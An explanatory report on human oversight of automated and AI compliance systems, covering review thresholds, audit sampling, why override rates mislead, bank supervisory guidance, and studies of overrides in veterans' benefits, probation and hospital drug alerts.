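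These gains are useful, but they don't settle how much human review a firm needs. In the main setup, analysts received nine tenths of the alerts by design. The method did no better than random assignment in one scenario, and in the two where false alarms carried the smallest penalty, it could not reliably predict which analysts would get which cases right. The analysts were simulated, and real ones get tired and change how they work. Most importantly, the method handles only alerts, so a fraudulent application that the alert model missed had no chance of being sent to an analyst.

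### When analysts run out of time

So far each review has carried a fixed burden, but in a busy department reviewing one item also delays every item behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) include this delay in the rule they propose in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* Their system passes an answer to an expert when the expected loss from an error exceeds the burden of review, which is the expert's time plus the extra waiting that one more case causes. The confidence level at which the system acts alone therefore changes with the backlog, and when the queue is full the system passes nothing on. They assume that experts never make mistakes, which makes review look better than it would be in a real department.

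An overloaded team can instead spend less time on each item. *Queue & AI* (2026) assumes that the chance of an error escaping shrinks exponentially with review time. Under that assumption, if ten minutes catches 80% of errors, five minutes catches about 55% and twenty minutes about 96%. Halving the time loses less than half the catches, so quick reviews of many items can catch more errors than slow reviews of a few, as long as reviewers still examine each item properly. The paper also allows for errors that no amount of review time would catch.

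*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how a firm can miss a rise in errors as volume grows. Suppose a team can properly review 1,000 outputs a month, 2% of outputs are wrong, and analysts catch 80% of the errors they review. At 1,000 outputs there are 20 errors, of which analysts catch 16 and miss 4. If volume then doubles and the team stays the same size, half the outputs go unreviewed. Analysts still catch 16 errors, but there are now 40, so 24 get through. The firm sees 16 errors in both months, although the number reaching its customers or regulators has risen sixfold. The paper also cites evidence from patent offices that having less time for each item lowers the quality of review. When examiners get promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

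A firm that can review only a fixed number of items should choose those where review saves the most after subtracting its cost, and stop when the net saving reaches zero. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves this for its model and shows that each additional review is worth no more than the one before. If the last review was still worth far more than it cost, the team is too small.

### Labels from the system, and problems with no label

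This requires estimates of *p* and *L* for each item. Under severity routing, the system under review often supplies both. In the security design from Fatouros and colleagues, for example, an AI agent records a severity and a confidence score for each finding.

Errors in the severity and confidence estimates are likely to occur together. A single misreading of a policy can lead the system to estimate a $50,000 problem at $2,000 and assign 99% confidence to its answer. The calculation then gives a value of $16, and the item skips review even though review by a person would be especially useful.

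A firm can reduce this problem by basing severity on facts that the system doesn't produce, such as the amount of money involved, the customer's existing risk rating or the regulation at issue. Fixed rules like Kang's do something similar, but they cannot correct a system that overlooked the relevant facts.

A missed problem is harder to deal with. The design from Fatouros and colleagues assigns severity to findings, so a problem that produces no finding has no severity label. ComplianceNLP missed about one full gap in five, and those gaps had no "critical" flag for a routing rule to act on.

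*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two approaches to reviewing cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Staff either review only the cases that AI flags or also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flags 60% of the errors it is able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reach it with the combined approach. Raising that rate to 100% would not help with types of error that the AI cannot detect. Ordinary review can find those, but only in unflagged cases. A flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards, so any flagged error that the reviewer fails to correct remains.

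A firm can still estimate the value of reviewing cleared items as a group. It needs the average loss from a hidden problem and the share of cleared items that contain one, which it can learn only by having people look. Saketos and colleagues show how a system that learns from its reviewers can get stuck with a wrong estimate of its own accuracy. When the system accepts an answer without review, nobody finds out whether it was right. If the early results for a class of answers happen to be good, the system stops sending that class to the expert and never corrects its over-optimistic estimate. Their remedy is to act on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. For a compliance department, the equivalent would be to review each new class of output heavily at first. Once review stops, the firm also needs another source of evidence, in case the system or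 its inputs change.

### U.S. Bank's alert limits

In February 2018 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged U.S. Bancorp, the owner of the fifth-largest bank in the United States, with failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and failing to report suspicious activity. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the company accepted responsibility and agreed to a $528 million penalty in return for a two-year deferral of the charges. FinCEN's settlement added $70 million. The case concerned both the bank's failure to report a payday lender and how it decided which alerts its investigators would see.

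U.S. Bank used ordinary commercial monitoring software, not language models. One of its tools scored every transaction each month by how unusual it was for that customer. Banks normally choose a score that represents a certain level of risk and investigate everything above it. U.S. Bank instead set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts, which it cut from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009 while the bank grew. These details come from the statement of facts the company agreed with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

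The bank's memos usually justified the cuts as a way to focus on a second tool, a set of 22 rules that were better at detecting suspicious activity. But the bank also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and as early as 2005 an internal document described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In June 2013 more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, triggered alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

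Another filter, described in FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), blocked new alerts on any account that had had one in the previous 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank reviewed three of its monitoring rules in 2013 and concluded that the filter had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. An account that had just proved suspicious would ordinarily deserve more attention, so the filter worked against the expected-cost rule.

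The bank had good evidence that its limits were too tight. From at least 2007 it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators review a sample of items just short of the alert threshold to see whether the threshold should move. In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer reported that 17 of 47 such items had led to a suspicious activity report (36%, misstated in the memo as 26%). By November 2011 the average share of items leading to a report ranged from 30% to 80% across the four rules tested. FinCEN puts the average at 50%.

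At 50%, investigators would find one reportable case for every two extra alerts they opened. If each investigation cost $500, for example, the bank was declining to spend $1,000 to find each reportable case. A threshold is about right when the next item below it is worth roughly what it costs to review. By that standard, U.S. Bank's was far too high. Some staff wanted to lower it but didn't have enough investigators for the extra alerts.

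In about April 2012 the bank ended the testing. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers it identified would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. According to the statement of facts, the bank ended the testing mainly because it kept finding reportable activity that the bank lacked the resources to address. The decision fits Reed and colleagues' concern that a firm that monitors may have to act on what it learns.

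A new anti-money-laundering officer then ordered an end to the limit on the scoring tool. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, which they had chosen to reproduce the old limit of about 500 alerts. The bank still had a staffing cap in practice, although its threshold was now formally based on scores. Anyone auditing a tiered system could miss a cap like this unless they ask how the thresholds were chosen.

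After a consent order with its main regulator in 2015, the bank went back over six months of transactions without the old restrictions. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. About 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, far below the 30% to 80% in the earlier tests. The comparison is loose, because the later review covered more kinds of activity, including money transfers by people who weren't customers. But a lower rate is unsurprising, because items just below a threshold are usually the most suspicious of those nobody reviews, so their rate overstates the rate among the rest.

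Below-threshold testing can therefore show that a cut-off is in the wrong place, but it cannot measure how much a system misses overall. It does not find items that the system scored very low by mistake. ComplianceNLP's clearances depend on a match score and a cut-off too. A policy wrongly given a high match score would be far from the cut-off, so the same kind of testing would not find it.

### How much an audit sample can show

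To estimate the overall miss rate, a firm needs an audit sample, which is a random sample of the items it otherwise leaves unreviewed. Every cleared item must have a known chance of selection, including those the system was sure about.

Suppose a system clears 2,000 items a month and the firm audits 5% of them, or 100. If 0.5% of cleared items hide a problem, the system misses about 10 problems a month. The chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.995 to the 100th power, or about 61%. In most months, a manager who reads only the latest audit report would therefore see no errors.

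A run of clean samples limits how high the miss rate could plausibly be. The usual upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean run that long would occur only 5% of the time. For *n* clean samples, that limit is about 3/*n*.

| Clean samples in a row | Months of auditing at 100 a month | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Missed problems a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0% | 59 |
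| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.1% | 2 |

So the firm needs about 600 clean samples, or six months of auditing, before it can say with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 0.5%. This assumes that the system stays the same. If the vendor installs a new model in the fourth month, the earlier samples came from a system that the firm no longer uses.

Even a 0.5% miss rate may be too high. With a $40 review, an 80% catch rate and a $50,000 loss, the break-even miss rate was 0.1%. At 0.5%, reviewing all 2,000 cleared items would cost $80,000 a month and prevent about $400,000 in losses, so the firm should review them all. To justify leaving them unreviewed at the same level of confidence, it would need about 3,000 sampled items with no misses, which would take two and a half years at 100 a month. To get an answer sooner, the firm would have to pay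 for a larger monthly sample, and auditing 600 items in one month would cost $24,000.

Requiring a sample with no misses also fails some good systems. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the chance that 600 sampled items contain no misses is only about 55%. A firm can allow for one miss and still reach the same 0.5% limit by planning a larger sample of about 950 items. It has to choose the sample size and the number of misses it will tolerate before it starts. If it restarts the count after every miss, even a poor system will eventually produce 600 clean items in a row.

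The auditors will also miss some problems. If they catch 80% of the problems in the samples they review, the firm needs about 750 clean samples instead of 600 to support the same claim.

A firm can improve its chance of finding a missed problem with the same 100 reviews by sampling some groups more heavily than others. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 cleared items involve high-risk customers, and 8 of the 10 missed problems are among them. A simple random sample of 100 has about a 39% chance of including at least one miss. If the firm instead takes 50 items at random from the high-risk group and 50 from the other 1,800, the chance rises to about 88%. Items just below an alert threshold could form another group, which would keep the advantages of U.S. Bank's tests without relying on them alone. To estimate the overall miss rate, the firm then has to weight each group's miss rate by the group's size.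 Without weighting, this audit would find about two misses in 100 on average and suggest a miss rate of 2%, four times the true rate of 0.5%.

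## What an override rate measures

An override rate costs far less to obtain than an audit sample large enough to be useful, because analysts generate the data every time they accept or reject an output. Managers can have a new figure every week. The rate depends on how often the system is wrong, but also on which outputs the firm shows to analysts, how many of those they check, and how good their judgement is. It would equal the share of outputs that the system gets wrong if analysts checked everything the system produced and never made a mistake.

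### Three denominators

An override rate is usually the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs shown to analysts. A firm could instead divide by all the outputs the system produced, or only by those that analysts actually checked, and the resulting rates can differ widely.

The invented system raised 120 findings on 1,000 items, and 30 of those findings were false alarms. Suppose the bank shows analysts only the findings. They properly check 80, which are typical of the rest, and accept the other 40 without looking. They find and reject 20 false alarms among the 80.

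| Denominator | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs | 20 | 2% |
| The 120 findings shown to analysts | 20 | 17% |
| The 80 findings that analysts checked | 20 | 25% |

A vendor may quote an override rate of 2% and an auditor 25% for the same month. Only the 25% matches the true share of findings that are false alarms. It is also harder to calculate, because the 120 entries in the decision log usually look alike whether or not anyone checked the evidence behind them.

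The direction of an override matters too. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference on risk management, distinguishes rejecting a risk that the system approved from accepting one that it rejected. In compliance, the equivalents are reversing a clearance and dismissing a finding. Analysts who see only findings can only dismiss them, so their override rate reflects false alarms but not missed problems.

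A firm can therefore lower this rate by making the system flag less. Suppose the bank raises the system's threshold, and the system now produces 60 findings, of which 54 are real. If analysts check everything and make no mistakes, the override rate on findings falls from 25% to 10%, but the number of missed problems rises from 10 to 46.

### Errors, disagreements and escalations

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. It depends on the system and the items it receives, not on what analysts do. Measuring it requires some form of ground truth, which is why firms often use the override rate instead.

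The disagreement rate is the share of outputs on which an analyst's own judgement differs from the system's. To measure it properly, the firm needs analysts to judge items without seeing the system's conclusions. Analysts can disagree with an output without overriding it. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a written reason and a supervisor's signature, an analyst who would have called a policy gap "moderate" may well leave it as "major".

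An analyst may also agree with every conclusion in a draft but still rewrite it in the bank's house style. Counting such edits as overrides can raise the rate a great deal. On L1 AML Bench, judging the written record as well as the decision roughly doubled the share of outputs that an analyst would reject.

Escalation means passing an item to someone more senior or more specialised, and it often signals agreement with the system. The analyst confirmed the critical liquidity gap that ComplianceNLP flagged and escalated it to the head of treasury, without overriding anything. If an analyst closes an alert that the system marked for escalation, the override rate goes up and the escalation rate goes down.

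Escalation can also hide a system's mistakes. An analyst who doubts an alert but isn't sure may send it to a level 2 investigator instead of rejecting it. If the investigator closes it, the level 1 log still shows that the analyst agreed with the system. To count such cases, a bank has to follow each alert to its final outcome.

### What goes into the rate

A short formula connects the override rate to the error rate. Let *v* be the share of outputs that analysts check independently, which is the re-verification rate, and *e* the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *s* be the chance that an analyst who checks a wrong output overrides it, and *f* the chance that an analyst who checks a right output overrides it anyway. The override rate *r*, as a share of the outputs put before analysts, is then

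*r* = *v* × [*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

The first term in the brackets counts justified overrides and the second counts mistaken ones. The formula assumes that analysts accept whatever they don't check, and that they are as likely to check a right output as a wrong one.

Suppose analysts receive 1,000 outputs, of which 12% are wrong. They check 80% of the wrong outputs (96 of 120) and 80% of the right ones (704 of 880). Of the outputs they check, they override 90% of the wrong ones (about 86) and 2% of the right ones (about 14). They therefore override about 100 outputs, or 10% of the total.

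A few months later, the override rate has fallen to 5%. The system may have improved, so that only 4.9% of its outputs are wrong. Or it may be as good as before, but analysts now check 40% of outputs instead of 80%, perhaps because they trust it more or have more work.

| | At the start | Analysts check less | System improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked (*v*) | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Outputs wrong (*e*) | 12% | 12% | 4.9% |
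| Override rate (*r*) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs that survive review | 3.4% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Right outputs that analysts spoil | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The last two rows are shares of all outputs. The share that are wrong and survive is *e* × (1 − *v* × *s*). It more than doubles when analysts check less and falls by more than half when the system improves, although the override rate is 5% in both cases. A manager who granted the system more autonomy because of that rate would be right if the system had improved, but badly wrong if analysts were checking less.

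Analysts could also check just as many outputs but less thoroughly. If *s* fell from 90% to 38% and nothing else changed, the override rate would again be 5%, and 8.4% of outputs would be wrong but not overridden. Fewer mistaken overrides could not explain a drop this large, because eliminating them entirely would lower the rate only from 10% to 8.6%.

The formula also shows that a 5% override rate is consistent with very different error rates. With *s* and *f* at their original values, the system's error rate is about 3.4% if analysts check every output, but about 26% if they check one in five. In the second case, more than a fifth of all outputs would be wrong and go uncorrected.

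Less checking also makes review less valuable. In the expected-cost rule, *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches an error, which here equals *v* × *s*. When analysts halve their checking, *d* falls from 72% to 36%, so the firm gets half the benefit from each output it sends for review. The override rate also falls, which makes it look as though there are fewer errors to catch.

If the firm knows how many outputs analysts checked, it can divide the override rate by *v* to get the share of checked outputs that analysts override. In the example, this share starts at 12.6%. It stays the same when analysts check less and falls to 6.3% when the system improves, so the firm can use it to tell those two explanations apart. The firm can't use it to distinguish a better system from analysts who check as often as before but miss more errors.

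### When analysts choose what to check

Analysts don't normally choose at random which outputs to check, and a good analyst looks harder at the ones that seem doubtful. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, similarly requires banks' procedures for human review of model-produced credit ratings to focus on errors that come from the model's known weaknesses.

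How well analysts choose which outputs to check can matter more than how many they check. Suppose 120 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and analysts again cut their checking from 800 outputs to 400.

| How analysts choose the 400 | Wrong outputs among them | Override rate | Wrong outputs that survive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pick out the doubtful ones well | 96 | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| They choose at random | 48 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
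| They mostly pick the easy ones | 24 | 2.9% | 9.8% |

Analysts who choose well which findings to check can halve their checking without letting more errors through, and their override rate barely changes. In the table, the worst results occur with the lowest override rate.

Both kinds of selection are plausible. Analysts learn where a system tends to go wrong, but they also have quotas, and the longest files are the easiest to put off. The models in L1 AML Bench did worst on complex alerts. An analyst who skims those and carefully checks the simple ones would have a respectable re-verification rate but find very few errors.

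Selection also makes the correction for *v* unreliable. Analysts who are good at choosing doubtful outputs to check override 23% of what they check, up from 12.6% when they checked 800, even though the system hasn't changed. To interpret the rate per checked output, a firm needs to know how analysts chose those outputs, or to choose some at random itself.

Analysts may also reject outputs without checking them. If a monitoring rule has a reputation for useless alerts, they may close all of its alerts on sight. The bank then has a high override rate on those alerts but almost no human review of them.

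### Equal rates with opposite results

Most overrides so far have been correct, but the override rate doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two analysts review the same 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and each analyst overrides 100 outputs. For simplicity, every output is a yes or a no, so each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
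| Errors corrected | 90 | 10 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 20 | 180 |

Analysts A and B both have an override rate of 10%, but A removes four fifths of the errors, while B nearly doubles them. B overrides 10% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, as the bank would expect from someone who picked 100 outputs at random. The bank would get better results by accepting every output without B's review.

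Analyst B's 10% override rate happens to equal the system's true error rate here, so someone who compared the two might conclude that review was working perfectly.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides help when more than half of them are right, but in compliance the costs are rarely equal. In the earlier invented example, a missed problem costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $2,000. At those figures, reversing clearances saves money on average if the analyst is right more than once in 26 attempts, while dismissing findings saves money only if the analyst is right more than 25 times in 26, because each mistaken dismissal misses a real problem. Pooling both kinds of override into one override rate, or even one success rate, hides this difference.

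The bank can learn which kind of analyst it has only by auditing the overrides themselves.

### Changes in the mix of work

An override rate can also change when the system and the analysts stay the same. Suppose analysts override 2% of 900 easy items and 30% of 100 hard ones. That makes 18 overrides on the easy items and 30 on the hard ones, for an overall rate of 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%.

The bank then decides that the easy items no longer need review. Analysts now see only the 100 hard items and still override 30 of them, so the override rate rises from 4.8% to 30%. The analysts are making the same decisions about the same hard items as before, but a board member who follows the headline number would think the system had collapsed.

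Graduated autonomy produces this composition effect by design, since it removes the most reliable classes of output from analyst review first. The override rate on the outputs still under review should therefore tend to rise when a programme is going well. The rate falls when a bank extends the system to simple new work. Another 1,000 easy items at 2% would bring the 4.8% down to 3.4% without improving anything.

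The mix also matters for any rule that ties autonomy to a threshold. Kang sensibly applies the condition of a rejection rate below 5% to one type of task at a time, but someone has to decide what counts as a type. If the bank treats all 1,000 items as one type, their 4.8% rejection rate meets the condition, and they all move to lighter review, including the hard items, even though analysts reject nearly a third of the hard ones.

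A change in the mix of easy and hard items can hide a decline in performance. Suppose the override rate rises from 2% to 3% on easy items and from 30% to 35% on hard ones, while the number of hard items falls from 100 to 30 in every 1,000. The overall rate still falls, from 4.8% to about 4.0%.

The standard remedy is to calculate a rate for each group and combine the rates using the same weights every time. With the original mix of 900 and 100, the new rates give 62 overrides in 1,000, or 6.2%, which shows the deterioration. But once the easy items leave review, the bank no longer has a current rate for them, so it has to keep sending analysts a random sample of them.

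Smaller groups also give noisier rates. If the true override rate on hard items is 30%, the observed rate in a month with 100 of them will usually fall between 21% and 39% by chance alone. With only 30 items the range is much wider, so a bank that splits its work into many types may need several months of data to distinguish a real change in any one type from chance.

### How bank supervisors read overrides

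Bank supervisors were thinking about overrides long before language models, mostly in lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told banks in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) to review how their overrides performed. It also listed "excessive overrides" among the ways banks were misusing credit scores. On that reading, a high override rate points to undisciplined staff.

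The best-known US guidance instead attributes overrides mainly to shortcomings in the model. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and bankers know it as SR 11-7, the letter number of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted the text in 2017 with minor changes. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats overrides as evidence that the model has limits or is in some way "not performing as intended". It describes a high override rate, or an override process that consistently improves results, as "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

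This reading of a high rate is reasonable, and the formula supports it up to a point. Analysts can at most check every output and catch every error, so the override rate puts a minimum on the error rate. If they wrongly override 2% of the right outputs they check, an override rate of 10% means that at least 8% of the system's outputs are wrong. But the minimum depends on *f*, and analysts like B can produce a 10% rate with a much better system, which is presumably the kind of problem the OCC had in mind in 1997.

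A low override rate doesn't put an upper limit on how often the system is wrong, because analysts who don't check its findings won't override them. The 2011 guidance doesn't claim that a low rate shows a model is sound. In a nearby passage about comparing a model with an independent benchmark, the agencies accept close agreement as evidence in the model's favour but warn against "a false degree of comfort". An analyst's agreement deserves at least as much caution, since the analyst has usually seen the system's answer first.

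The agencies also noticed that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. The agencies had business managers in mind, but the same could be true of an analyst with a long queue, who can finish a case by accepting a clearance but has to start an investigation after reversing one. If so, *s* would be lower for missed problems than for false alarms, and the overrides in the log would under-represent missed problems, the more serious kind of error.

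Both the 2011 guidance and the Basel standard call for banks to track how overrides perform as well as count them, which would distinguish analyst A from analyst B. The FDIC's text tells banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to "track and analyze override performance". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires this of banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need: "Banks must identify overrides and separately track their performance."

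Checking whether an override was right is much easier in lending than in anti-money-laundering work. If a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model rejected, the bank eventually finds out whether the borrower repays, but if the officer turns down someone the model approved, it never does. With a money laundering alert, the bank seldom learns the truth, whether the analyst escalates or dismisses it. A compliance department can therefore easily count its overrides but usually can't tell which ones were right.

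Some supervisors go further and limit overrides. *Input and Output Overrides*, part of the model standards of the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE), requires institutions to control how often and by how much staff override models. Institutions must also recalibrate or replace any model whose inputs or outputs staff override frequently and materially. These limits make sense in lending, where a business line may want to approve profitable customers whom the model rejects. The central bank explicitly forbids ignoring an approved model because its results are commercially unwelcome.

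In compliance review, such a limit could do harm. A manager close to the limit has a reason to discourage overrides, and analysts can comply by accepting outputs they doubt. The rate would then fall because *v* or *s* had fallen. The CBUAE does require institutions to investigate why staff override a model and whether its weaknesses are the cause, but such an investigation can't cover overrides that analysts decided not to make.

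In the United States, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides, which the 2011 guidance advised banks to analyse. It still recommends that banks monitor models and compare their outputs with real outcomes, and it discusses "overlays" and adjustments to a model's output. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work, and the OCC rescinded its 1997 bulletin, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

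SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. That leaves out most of the systems that draft findings for analysts, though it still covers conventional statistical models that score transactions. Even for those models, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank simply for departing from it. A bank can still get into trouble if poor management of a model leads it to break the law. Banks can still choose to follow the 2011 advice on overrides, and the advice to track how overrides perform remains sound.

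The OCC began to fill the gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the US government's new term for AI. According to a footnote, the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It sets no requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it does suggest that monitoring could cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. An override rate is poorly suited to monitoring such events. If an analyst catches one $50,000 mistake in 1,000 outputs, the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the same as for a $50 mistake, and if the analyst misses it, the rate doesn't change.

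## Evidence on whether overrides are correct

Banks seldom learn whether an analyst was right to reject an alert. Auditors and researchers have been better able to check such decisions in veterans' benefits, probation, hospital prescribing and child protection, where staff can also reject a computer system's output. In some of these studies nearly all the overrides were right, and in others most were wrong. The results differ partly because some studies judged overrides against a written rule, and others used a later arrest, an expert's opinion or a recalculated score.

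### Overrides and system errors

A system error is an output that is wrong for the case at hand, and a person can override a correct output or accept a wrong one. Suppose hospital software warns that a patient is allergic to a drug, and the doctor prescribes it anyway because the patient took it last year without trouble. The override was right and the warning was wrong for this patient, even though the software applied its rule as written. If the doctor had been thinking of a different patient, the mistake would be the doctor's, but the log entry would look the same.

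People also override outputs that are correct but incomplete. A tool may estimate a child's risk accurately, but the decision to investigate also depends on whether someone visited the family last week. An override in such a case doesn't show that either the tool or the person made a mistake.

The distinction matters most when a firm uses overrides to improve its system. The firm can supply a fact the system lacked or narrow a rule that is too broad. But if the analyst was wrong, retraining the system on that override would train it to repeat the mistake.

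### Veterans' benefits

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, pays disability compensation to almost six million people. Its claims processors use rules-based software that warns them about possible conflicts with regulations and calculates disability ratings and start dates. They can override a warning or a calculation if they give a reason.

The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs checked whether 244 randomly sampled overrides from April to September 2024 followed regulations and policy. The inspector general's report, *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), projects the results to about 50,800 overrides in those six months. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) agreed with the results.

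| What the processor overrode | Estimated overrides | Number sampled | Wrong decision | Right decision, inadequate reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against another medical examination | 660 | 137 | 73% | 2% |
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 18% | 18% |
| Prompt to consider an extra "housebound" payment | 11,400 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Disability rating calculator | 12,600 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
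| Start-date calculator | 160 | 12 | 0% | 0% |

In one case, a veteran's temporary 100% disability rating should have dropped to 10% after six months. The processor overrode a warning, ordered another examination and kept the rating at 100%. This cost about $16,000 in overpaid benefits and $490 for the examination.

About 9,900 of the 26,600 overrides in the first two rows (37%) failed the audit. In about 5,200 of those, the decision was wrong, and in the other 4,700 it was correct but the processor justified it badly. The auditors judged justifications against a loose standard, because the VBA had never published one and gave them a general definition when they asked.

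Across all five types, about 10% of overrides were wrong, but the error rate was nearly three quarters in one small group.

The projections are also less precise than they look. About 4,700 of the projected 5,200 wrong decisions are extrapolated from 11 overrides in the sample of 61, and the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from about 3,000 to 7,300. The samples with no errors are weak evidence of a low error rate. A sample of 10 overrides with no errors is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 26%, and a sample of 24 with a rate as high as 12%.

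A 2025 VBA review that focused on the rating calculator found only about 64% of overrides accurate, whereas the inspector general found none wrong among 24. If the true figure were 64%, the chance of drawing 24 correct overrides in a row would be about 1 in 45,000, so the two reviews must have covered different overrides or applied different standards. On repeat examinations, the VBA was more lenient, finding about 56% of overrides accurate where the inspector general found about a quarter. Checking an override involves a good deal of judgement, even with written rules and access to the same files.

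The audit covered only overrides. It cannot show how many warnings processors accepted when they should have rejected them.

### Federal probation

US federal probation officers score each person they supervise on 15 risk factors. The total places the person in one of four risk levels, which set how closely officers supervise them. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can change it with a supervisor's approval.

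*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers assessed with a risk assessment tool between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the tool for 27,480 of them (10.6%), and about 99% of these overrides raised the risk level. The study also tracked new arrests within 24 months.

The AUC measures how well the risk levels predicted arrest. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Among the people with overrides, the tool's original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' revised levels scored 0.56. After the changes, the "moderate" and "high" groups had the same arrest rate, 16.9%.

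Many of these overrides involved little individual judgement. Almost half followed a policy on people convicted of sex offences, and officers moved 93% of that group to the top level. The revised levels for this group scored 0.51, barely better than chance. When officers used their own discretion, the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Their most common reason for overriding was substance abuse, which the tool already counts.

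Using any new arrest as the outcome is also a questionable way to test whether these decisions were good. An officer may supervise someone closely because a new offence would be very serious, even if it is unlikely. The expected-cost rule would sometimes support that, but the AUC gives an arrest for shoplifting the same weight as an arrest for rape.

An override can also affect the outcome used to judge it. If closer supervision prevents a crime, the person has no new arrest, and the officer appears to have overestimated the risk. Cohen and colleagues doubt this explanation because the overall arrest rate among people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the revised levels. But both figures count the same arrests among the same people, so they would match whatever effect supervision had.

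Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, take the opposite view of a similar pattern. They studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels. When officers chose closer supervision than the tool recommended, the share of people arrested again within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when officers followed the tool. Choosing lighter supervision made no clear difference.

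They credit the closer supervision, but their evidence isn't conclusive either. The state assigned officers to parolees at random, according to the paper, but the officers chose whom to override. The people they moved up were slightly older and had fewer earlier felony arrests than those they left alone, though more arrests for violence. The analysis adjusts for recorded differences, but some of those moved up may have been less likely to reoffend for reasons the data don't capture.

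A low arrest rate among people whom officers moved to closer supervision can mean that the officers were wrong about them or that the extra supervision prevented arrests. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the override.

### Hospital drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors reject most of the warnings. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data* (title shortened) gives an extreme case.

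In that study, staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023. This rate would be alarming if every override were careless, so researchers have asked experts to read patients' records and grade the overrides.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Across the studies, physicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and experts judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For allergy alerts, experts approved of at least 63% of overrides in every study that graded them, while for drug interaction alerts the figure ranged from 0% to 95%. The experts' judgments seem meaningful, because all five studies that looked at harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

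*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) shows how most overrides can be appropriate even when the override rate is very high. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, judging whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the prescribing doctor had responded well.

| | Relevant alert | Irrelevant alert | Total |
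|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrode it | 15 | 340 | 355 |
| Doctor followed it | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Reviewers could not judge the response | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 354 | 382 |

Doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts (93%), and 96% of those overrides were justified. Only 28 alerts were relevant, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still have overridden 354.

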